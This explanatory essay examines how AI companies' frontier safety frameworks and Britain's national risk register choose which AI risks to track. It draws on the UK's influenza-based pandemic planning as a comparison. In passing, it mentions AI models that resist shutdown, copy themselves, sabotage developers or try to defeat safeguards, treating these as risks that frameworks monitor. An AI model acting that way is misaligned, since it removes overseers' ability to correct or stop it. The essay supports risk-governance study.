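# How Framing Exercises Narrow or Widen the Set of AI Risks Institutions Consider

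## What framing exercises are, and what counts as a blind spot

A framing exercise is any structured activity an institution uses to decide which risks it will consider. In artificial intelligence (AI), these institutions are chiefly the companies that build the most capable models, the governments that plan for national emergencies, and the international summits where the two meet. None of them can study every way AI might do damage, so each applies an inclusion rule, which is a stated or unstated test that a risk must pass to get on the list. People disagree about what that rule should be, and the disagreement matters because officials and engineers prepare for the risks on the list, while there may be nobody watching for the rest.

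Hazard, harm and risk mean different things. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide for disaster planners, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A harm is the death, injury or damage itself, and risk is the likelihood of such losses within a given period. Hallett (2024) adopts a fuller definition of risk in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs into Britain's handling of Covid-19. That definition, from the former government chief scientific adviser Mark Walport, combines the hazard with people's exposure and vulnerability to it. For example, a river in flood is a hazard, and the damage it does to a street is a harm. The risk depends on how often the river floods, how many people live beside it, and how many of them cannot get upstairs.

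### Four ways of choosing what to consider

The organisers of a workshop choose the participants and the question, and both choices shape the answer. Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007) describe a contested case in *Empowering Designs*, a University of Sussex working paper. In 2001 several Indian and British organisations convened a citizens' jury in Andhra Pradesh to judge the state's plan for commercial farming, which included genetically modified crops. They picked 19 jurors, mostly from dalit (lowest-caste) and adivasi (indigenous) communities that had had no voice in the plan. The jurors rejected it. Officials in both countries called the process rigged. Stirling and colleagues, some of whom were involved in the episode, thought the selection was justified because the official planners had left the same people out.

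A taxonomy sorts risks into named categories. The United Nations' hazard profiles have eight, ranging from meteorological to societal hazards. The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, has three. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), summarises them as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Institutions often assign categories to different specialists, so a risk that falls between two categories can end up with nobody responsible for it.

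A scenario exercise starts from one imagined event. Planners may write the event down as a basis for their plans, or hold a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions as the event unfolds. Where the scenario begins affects what participants can practise. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal in October 2016 with more than 950 participants, began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic. The virus had already spread by then, so, as Hallett points out, nobody could practise stopping it at the outset.

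A summit agenda frames risks indirectly, because the governments that choose the topics also influence what experts study. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins traces the *International AI Safety Report* to a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from PR Newswire, announced the second edition ahead of India's AI Impact Summit. That edition covers general-purpose systems and what it calls emerging risks. A single-purpose program that screens job applicants is outside that scope, however much harm it does.

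### The choices inside every exercise

Whatever the format, the people running the exercise have to decide how severe a harm must be, how soon it could arrive, and whether it would come suddenly or build up over years. They also have to decide who causes it, who suffers it, and whether anyone can measure it.

The UK government has answered most of these questions. The Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that departments score each national risk for impact and for likelihood over the next two to five years, that malicious threats are distinct from accidents and natural hazards, and that slow-building problems are analysed separately. In 2014 and 2016, according to Hallett, officials also dropped any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. The question of who suffers got the least attention. For the inquiry, health inequality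 experts Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot reviewed the papers from 12 pandemic exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

Requiring risks to be measurable excludes more than it appears to. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, separates four states of knowledge. Under risk in the strict sense, analysts can put numbers on both the outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they can describe the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what counts as harm, and may still disagree after the event. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Analysts can dependably score only strict risks, so an institution that admits only scored risks will leave the others out or, as Stirling complains, give them numbers that convey false confidence.

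### The influenza scenario and Covid-19

Britain's pandemic planning is an example of these choices from outside AI. The government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious emergencies it might face and publishes a version of it as the national risk register. For each entry, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. Pandemic influenza ranked as the most serious civil emergency on the list from 2005 until just before Covid-19. In the 2019 scenario, half the population would fall ill and 820,000 people would die.

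A second scenario covered emerging infectious diseases other than influenza. Officials modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which was caused by a coronavirus and led to only one confirmed case in Britain. In 2019 they put the scenario's toll at 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties. They had no scenario of intermediate severity between this one and the first. Covid-19, also caused by a coronavirus, killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the opening part of its current pandemic strategy. This was more than a thousand times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario.

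The gap arose partly because officials deliberately grouped similar risks under one scenario and assumed that influenza was representative enough to stand for every pandemic. The slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". Experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it still is. The advisory committee behind the SARS-sized scenario had called an emerging infectious disease "likely" and "probable", but cautioned that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact more closely. The Department of Health and Social Care still adopted SARS as its sole model.

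Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything. She said the system identified capabilities and relied on adapting them quickly, and that her unit did not have the capacity to work up several pandemic scenarios. This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants a longer list of risks has to answer it, but there were few capabilities to adapt. The influenza strategy assumed that the virus would spread whatever anyone did, so officials never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

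It is harder to say how much of the failure came from choosing the wrong virus. Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, but she counts reliance on a single scenario as only one of five flaws in the assessment of risk. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told her that the bigger error was planning to cope with mass death instead of preventing it. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but Exercise Cygnus partly supports his view, because its participants found the country unready even for a severe influenza pandemic. A wider list would have shown officials the risk of a pandemic coronavirus, but they would still have needed to build the laboratories.

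The UK government has since changed the frame. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office acknowledged that the worst case had been based on influenza and reported that its approach now includes all five routes of transmission, which the government lists as respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and living carriers such as mosquitoes. Planners who sort threats by route do not have to guess which organism will come next. The scenario for Exercise Pegasus, the national rehearsal of autumn 2025, was also deliberately unlike earlier pandemics.

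The strategy still quotes only one worst case from the 2025 register, although the UK government (2025) had promised to review how to give additional scenarios more prominence. That worst case is a respiratory pandemic with half the population ill and 840,000 dead, which is very close to the old influenza figure. The strategy's frame is wider than before but still limited. The Faculty of Public Health objects in its *FPH policy response to the DHSC pandemic preparedness strategy 2026* (2026) that the focus remains on diseases and routes of transmission, even though climate change is also bringing infectious threats.

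### A test for blind spots

Hindsight can make any disaster look like an oversight, so the term "blind spot" needs a strict meaning. A harm is a blind spot for an institution when three things are true:

1. Someone could have named the harm at the time.
2. An inclusion rule kept it off the list.
3. No other process in the institution owned it.

A pandemic coronavirus meets all three conditions. Planners needed no special foresight to name it, because SARS and the deadlier MERS had both caused outbreaks in the previous two decades. The World Health Organization listed both as research priorities, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. Hallett rejected the claim, made to the inquiry by several departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. Planners excluded a pandemic coronavirus under a rule that assumed one influenza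 scenario could represent all pandemics.

The government had more of a defence on ownership. England had a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, and the health department's top official said that it ran in parallel with the pandemic strategy. But planners designed it for small numbers of patients, and its four new centres for airborne disease had eight beds between them. Successive risk assessments also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, received nothing, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Exercise Alice, a rehearsal of a MERS outbreak in February 2016, produced 12 actions, including a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and a briefing on how South Korea had handled the disease. The Department of Health assigned none of them to anyone.

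A deliberate exclusion differs from a blind spot because the institution knows about the risk and either gives a reason for leaving it off one list or assigns it to another process. For example, the World Health Organization left influenza off its research list because the list was meant to find gaps in research, and influenza was already well known and had vaccines.

An institution can deliberately exclude a risk, explain why, and still leave a blind spot. Hammond had a real reason for not writing more scenarios, a shortage of capacity, but no one was responsible for the risk of a pandemic coronavirus. The most revealing check is therefore usually whether anyone is responsible for the risk.

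The first condition is the hardest to apply, because whether it is met depends on the date. Stirling and colleagues class the early history of damage to the ozone layer as ignorance. The possibility had not occurred to regulators, so they could hardly have listed it. Warnings came later, and Stirling notes that people outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice them. Once a warning exists, an institution can no longer claim that nobody could have named the harm.

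### Opening up and closing down

An exercise can draw on a wide range of people and evidence and still reach a narrow conclusion. Andy Stirling distinguishes between appraisal that "opens up" and appraisal that "closes down", where appraisal means any process of gathering knowledge to inform a decision. In the account by Stirling and colleagues, appraisal closes down when it ends in one recommendation, or very few, with little explanation of the assumptions behind it. It opens up when it ends in several reasonable courses of action and shows under which assumptions each one looks best. The Andhra Pradesh jury had broad input because it heard from farmers whom the planners had ignored, but it closed down by delivering a single verdict. A small panel of experts could have narrow input and still open up by publishing its disagreements.

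Closing down can conceal a lot of disagreement. In the late 1990s, researchers asked twelve senior advisers to the British government on genetically modified crops to rank six farming strategies by sustainability. The advisory committees usually issued precise joint recommendations, but the advisers' individual rankings differed starkly. Stirling and colleagues found the same pattern in 63 studies of the risks of electricity supply, where results varied so widely that they could support almost any ranking of the options. Someone reading a committee's recommendation could not have known how much it depended on who took part, though this doesn't prove that any particular recommendation was wrong.

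Stirling and colleagues grant that closing down has a benefit, since officials given one clear recommendation know what to do and can justify doing it. Someone has to decide how many hospital beds to pay for. Stirling replies that officials can still reach decisions when appraisal opens up, and that those decisions are then more honestly political. The influenza scenario shows a danger of closing down. As early as 2010, Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, recorded unease that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

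There are five competing views about which AI risks institutions should focus on. The first is that they should focus on a short list of severe risks that companies can measure and test for, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The second is that they should plan around sudden emergencies, because governments must have a response to these ready in advance. The third is that they should start from the harms people already suffer, because these have victims and evidence. The fourth is that they should include slow and structural risks, which arise as AI shifts incentives, institutions or the balance of power without any single misuse or malfunction. The fifth is that they should put benefits and access first, and treat going without useful AI as a harm in its own right.

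## The case for a short list of severe, measurable risks

Most large AI companies have adopted the first view. Each has published a frontier framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests its most capable models for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Supporters of this approach argue that attention is scarce and should go to risks that are severe, new, hard to reverse and traceable to a model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, these frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

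### Why keep the list short

The fullest statement of the argument is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members already have policies for a broad range of risks. For most of these, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, a company can release a product, monitor it and fix problems as they appear. But some harms could happen with little warning and be impossible to repair. A company has to act on forecasts to prevent them, and it may have to hold back a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The Forum compares this with nuclear energy and finance, where managers also separate everyday risks from the few that need exceptional precautions.

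Exceptional precautions delay work and use computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on models that might be dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring can catch several kinds of trouble at once, so it does not have to grow with every risk added to a list, but each added risk does require more expert studies and specialised tests.

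The Forum thinks frontier frameworks are most valuable for risks with four features:

1. Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines.
2. Severity and scale: the result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
3. Credibility: there is a believable pathway to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
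4. Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once it starts.

The Forum also argues that governments generally agree that risks like these are serious and that international law already covers some of them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. A company that sells the same model in many countries has an obvious interest in a list nobody disputes. The argument may still be right, but a harm can be severe even if people dispute it.

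OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its frontier framework, sets a stricter rule. A risk must meet five criteria before the company fully tracks the capability behind it. It must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. It must be measurable, so that tests of the model closely reflect the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it.

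OpenAI credits Meta's February 2025 framework as one influence on these criteria. Meta's four tests were whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added measurability as a separate test, which makes sense if the list is meant to trigger action.

Companies set very different thresholds for severity. In money, OpenAI's threshold is about ten times the Forum's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would therefore count under that framework but fall well below the threshold OpenAI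 set for itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose a high threshold, explaining that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

### From expert workshop to threshold

Companies fill in the list through threat modelling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts begin by asking experts which severe risks deserve a closer look. The analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. They can also start from something a model does well and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both.

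Next, the organisers hold workshops where AI researchers meet specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They may add forecasting studies, surveys, tabletop exercises or histories of comparable technologies. The participants try to turn a broad fear, such as "AI could help terrorists", into a pathway specific enough to test. A usable pathway describes who the attackers are, how skilled they are, which tasks they would have to complete, which of those a model could help with, and what other tools they would need.

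In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI has two thresholds for each tracked area. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

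OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model, having decided in advance which scores would be worrying. It can follow these with slower studies by outside experts or in laboratories. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The scores alone do not settle the decision, because the group also has to judge how good the tests were.

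The fixed date of 2021 matters because if a company compared each new model only with rival models already on sale, every model might seem to add very little danger, even as the total rose. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also says that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Google, for example, may accept more risk from a release if similar models with few safeguards are already public.

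Framing enters this process at the workshop. A company that invites biosecurity experts will come away with detailed pathways for biological attacks. A harm from a field with no expert at the workshop is less likely to get a pathway, and without a pathway it cannot get a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is aware of this difficulty and reports that some developers also consult experts from fields outside the current scope.

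The approach passed a practical test in 2026. OpenAI had written its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025, long before it had a model that might meet it. One of the two ways a model can meet the threshold is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. The company imposed stricter controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet comply with them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to designate Astra its first Critical model.

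Here a short list did what its supporters want. The company had described the danger in advance, tested for it, and changed its behaviour at some disadvantage to itself. It was less prepared to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do at the Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company was still defining and introducing stronger security requirements in the weeks before and after the announcement.

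### Cyberattack and persuasion under the five criteria

OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list in April 2025 and removed persuasion. It stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they failed. It has not published a verdict on each criterion for cybersecurity either, although it must believe that cybersecurity passes all five. The verdicts below are therefore an interpretation of the published wording.

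| Criterion | Large-scale cyberattack | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes. A model finds flaws in software, and attackers use them against critical systems. | Passes. A model produces tailored messages, and a campaign uses them to change how people act in a crisis. |
| Measurable | Passes. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a protected system. | Doubtful. Testers can measure changes of opinion, but not easily the harm that follows. |
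| Severe | Passes. Attacks on industrial or military systems could kill thousands. | Usually fails. Much of the harm is political, and OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars. |
| Net new | Passes, because of the scale and the low cost. | Passes, for the same reason. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes. The damage can be immediate. | Usually fails. Opinions tend to change slowly, and opponents can reply. |

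Persuasion most clearly falls short on severity. If a government used a model to swing a close election, many people would call that a disaster, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it also led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. OpenAI's explanation supports this reading, since the sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the company's "specific definition of severe harms." The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it provides no way to measure damage to a political system.

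Lack of novelty is a weaker reason to exclude propaganda. Hacking is also old, but cybersecurity meets the novelty criterion because the criterion covers outcomes that are new in scale, in cost or in who can achieve them. The same wording applies to a campaign that writes a different message for every voter.

Measurement is the hardest criterion to judge. A researcher can show people a model's arguments and record how many change their minds, but it is much harder to estimate from that result how many people would be hurt if a hostile group used the model for a year. In 2026 OpenAI still described its approach to assessing manipulation as early-stage, although legal duties had by then brought the subject back into its documents. But Google has set a threshold for manipulation, so at least one company with comparable expertise believes it can test for the risk well enough to include it.

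OpenAI also gave a reason outside the five criteria. It believes that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as technical standards that show where content came from. This may well be true, but it concerns who should deal with a risk, and a risk can be severe even if a company is badly placed to deal with it alone.

### What the companies have added and dropped

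When OpenAI published the beta version of its framework in December 2023, it promised to track catastrophic risks through evaluations in several categories. Persuasion was one of them, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody has identified yet.

Version 2, from April 2025, drops persuasion and divides model autonomy into parts. It tracks self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, as a full category. Two other parts, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction and the ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, moved to a second tier called Research Categories, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. This tier is for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria for a full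 category. The search for unknown unknowns is no longer one of the framework's main elements. In its place, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside advice, and promises to review the categories periodically.

Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version with a new threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The third version also expanded Google's treatment of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced a lower tier of thresholds to catch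 less extreme risks sooner. So far Google has set these for weapons of mass destruction and for risks from automated AI research and misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. It has not set one for manipulation, which the framework still covers only when the potential harm is severe.

OpenAI and Google looked at much the same risk in the same year and reached opposite conclusions, although both wanted a short list of severe risks. They disagreed because they defined severity differently, trusted the available tests to different degrees, and probably also had different views of what their other policies could handle.

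Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

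The thresholds in version 3.4 include help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily. Another threshold, which is broad by the standards of frontier frameworks, covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. But for now Anthropic evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields.

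Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific details about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a model is safe. This weakens one argument for the short list, that its risks were supposed to have clear tests.

Other companies' lists differ. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NVIDIA's 2025 framework included persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focused on harms that might arise in its customers' work, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless found an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously against human intentions or rapidly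 improves itself. Each of its members covers at least two of these areas. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be, because the companies borrow from one another's frameworks.

OpenAI expects to revise its framework again. In August 2026, it announced that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", after the first results from Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company could continue any frontier training run of the kind it had paused.

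### Harms that nobody can yet describe

Threat modelling depends on somebody describing a harm. Google derives its thresholds from foreseeable paths to harm, and OpenAI requires a causal pathway as well as a test. In Andy Stirling's terms, these methods suit risk and can cope with some uncertainty, but they offer little against ignorance, where nobody has thought of the outcome. They can also lower the priority of risks that people have thought of. When OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its second tier, it cited physical barriers, such as access to nuclear material, and its inability to study the subject fully without classified information, rather than the severity of the harm. It also moved self-copying models there because the threat models were not mature enough, though the maturity of a threat model is a poor guide to how dangerous the capability is.

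OpenAI has been more flexible with self-improvement than with persuasion. It tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That risk doesn't fit well under a rule that requires an identifiable pathway to a specific kind of harm. Including it was probably sensible, but it shows that the criteria leave room for judgement.

The companies do look for new risks. OpenAI is developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories, and can promote a capability once those are ready. Google continues to assess whether other areas belong in its framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers study how people use models after release to find less obvious dangers. The Forum suggests using the same four features to decide whether a newly discovered risk belongs in a framework, so a company could search widely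 and still add few risks to its framework.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined how well the companies do this in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, with risk identification as one of four areas. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices found among the twelve. Almost all the companies lacked a systematic way of identifying unknown risks. The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and a company may do more in private than it writes down. But the gap in searching for unknown risks is hard to attribute to scoring alone, because OpenAI had once made that search a main element of its own framework.

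A defender of the short list can reply that nobody can set a threshold for a harm that nobody has identified, so protection against unforeseen harms should come from general safeguards. For example, OpenAI now monitors training and evaluation runs that involve tools, for all models above a certain capability, to detect unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff can look for this behaviour without knowing what catastrophe it might eventually cause. The argument is good for models that misbehave, but much weaker for harms that arise when a model works as its developers intended.

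Even general safeguards can depend on which risks are on the list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category in the 2025 framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that crossed only the High threshold for self-improvement needed stronger security, but not protection against it acting on its own.

### Whether other policies cover the rest

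The companies' main reply to critics is that a frontier framework is only one of their policies. Google has separate responsibility practices for other risks, and Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on the effects of AI on society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) assigns persuasion to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. By the test for blind spots, persuasion is a deliberate exclusion, because OpenAI knew about the risk, gave a reason for removing it, and moved it to other processes.

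A laboratory test of a model before release will not show the fake accounts, money and audience that an influence operation depends on. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often the better tool, and Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic found these cases through its work on misuse, without a persuasion threshold.

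The same announcement shows how a risk can become harder to follow when the rules on it are spread across ordinary policies. Anthropic already prohibited these operations, but in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. In October 2026 it combined those rules in a new section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect in November.

A usage policy restricts customers, whereas a frontier framework commits the company to hold back or protect a model that crosses a threshold. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, it kept its rules against political manipulation, but the framework no longer had a threshold that could delay a model for being too persuasive. A usage policy also helps most when somebody breaks it. The company has no account to ban if millions of customers follow the rules and their combined use causes harm.

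## The case for planning around sudden emergencies

AI companies choose risks they can test for in a model, while national emergency planners want events that responders can prepare for. In the planners' view, an entry in a national risk register is useful only if a hospital, fire service or water company can learn from it what might happen and how bad it could be, then decide what to buy, write down or practise. Weakened trust in public institutions may be a real and very serious effect of AI, but a fire chief can do little to prepare for it.

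The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives several examples of how to prepare for specific events. A nationwide power failure would strike without warning and quickly disrupt water, sewage, fuel and communications, so operators of critical sites should make sure their backup generators work. A pandemic would keep staff away for long periods, so businesses should plan for their absence. Food and housing providers should arrange emergency supplies with local councils in case of a flood. People can take these steps without agreeing on what would cause the emergency.

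The main reason to give sudden events priority is that they leave little time to respond. If AI slowly reduces the number of jobs for new graduates, a government can commission research, debate the results and change the law over several years. If hospitals lose power, it has only hours to act. Planners have limited staff and money, so it makes sense for them to start where a late response would be useless. They can also rehearse for a sudden event much more easily than for a gradual trend.

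Much of the practical work happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, and each writes a risk register for its area. In the guide's summary of their priorities, Derbyshire lists wildfires in the Peak District, Bedfordshire lists safety at Luton Airport, and Cumbria lists the resilience of satellite navigation. A few forums mention cybersecurity or growing reliance on technology, but none mentions AI. Local planners may see nothing about AI to prepare for, or they may be following a national register that includes no AI event for them to plan around.

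### How Britain scores an event

The government divides national risks into acute and chronic risks. Acute risks are discrete events, such as a fire, a flood or a terrorist attack, that call for a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks are problems that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence". The register covers acute risks, and officials assess chronic ones by a separate method.

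An acute risk reaches the register in four steps:

1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government about what could go wrong.
2. A lead government department takes ownership of each risk. This is normally the department that deals with the subject every day, and it must also see that plans for response and recovery exist.
3. The department prepares a reasonable worst-case scenario and scores its likelihood and impact.
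4. A panel of specialists reviews the assessment. According to the Cabinet Office, someone independent chairs each panel.

The department gives two scores, each from 1 to 5:

| Score | Likelihood within the time window | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Planners can compare a heatwave with a cyberattack because every risk is scored on the same scales. But the scales are so coarse that an event with a 1 in 600 chance gets the same likelihood score as one with a 1 in 20,000 chance.

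The British risk register uses a wider test of severity than the AI companies do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" cyberattack on data centres could cause up to 200 deaths and cost hundreds of millions of pounds. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. Officials can also score political damage on the British scale, but OpenAI's definition doesn't include it. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its framework, whereas the British government added interference in democracy to its register in 2026. These two harms overlap, so the institutions disagree partly because they chose to count different things.

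Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five, because malicious threats change more quickly. An AI system that escapes its operators' control doesn't fit this division well. Officials would presumably treat the escape as an accident, since nobody carried out an attack, and use the five-year window, even though AI changes at least as fast as any terrorist group.

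In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. If the five-month doubling continued, the tasks would be about 28 times longer after two years and about 4,000 times longer after five. The trend may well break before then, but an official estimating the likelihood of an AI accident over five years would be guessing about systems very unlike today's.

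### AI in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions

Tech Monitor reported that the government's 2023 register described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", including an increase in harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. But the Cabinet Office left chronic risks off the list to keep it usable for practitioners, and said the government was setting up a separate process for them.

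This exclusion was deliberate and had a sensible reason, but the other process was slow to arrive. The UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, six months after that year's register and about two years after promising a new process. The Cabinet Office developed the analysis with the Government Office for Science. It covers 26 risks, including AI, in seven themes, one of which is technology and cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office intends planners to use it alongside the register, which remains the government's main assessment of acute risks.

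The 2026 register, published on 14 July, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, for a total of 95. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) puts the number of new risks at seven. Together, that announcement and the guide name eight, because the guide omits the attack on police systems.

| New entry | The event | Link with AI in the guide or announcement |
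|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and steal information | AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | Malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems | Same |
| Cyberattack on police systems | Malware spreads across many police forces | Same |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Data services fail across the country | Reliance on vulnerable technology in general |
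| Digital resilience failure | A mass IT outage | Same |
| Interference in democracy | Attacks on elections, intimidation, or hacked and leaked information | None |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Courts and related services come under sudden strain | None |
| Damage to the gas transmission network | An accident damages the network | None |

None of these events, nor any of the other risks named in the guide, begins with an AI system failing or acting on its own. The guide presents AI as something that makes existing kinds of emergencies more likely. According to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled attackers to carry them out.

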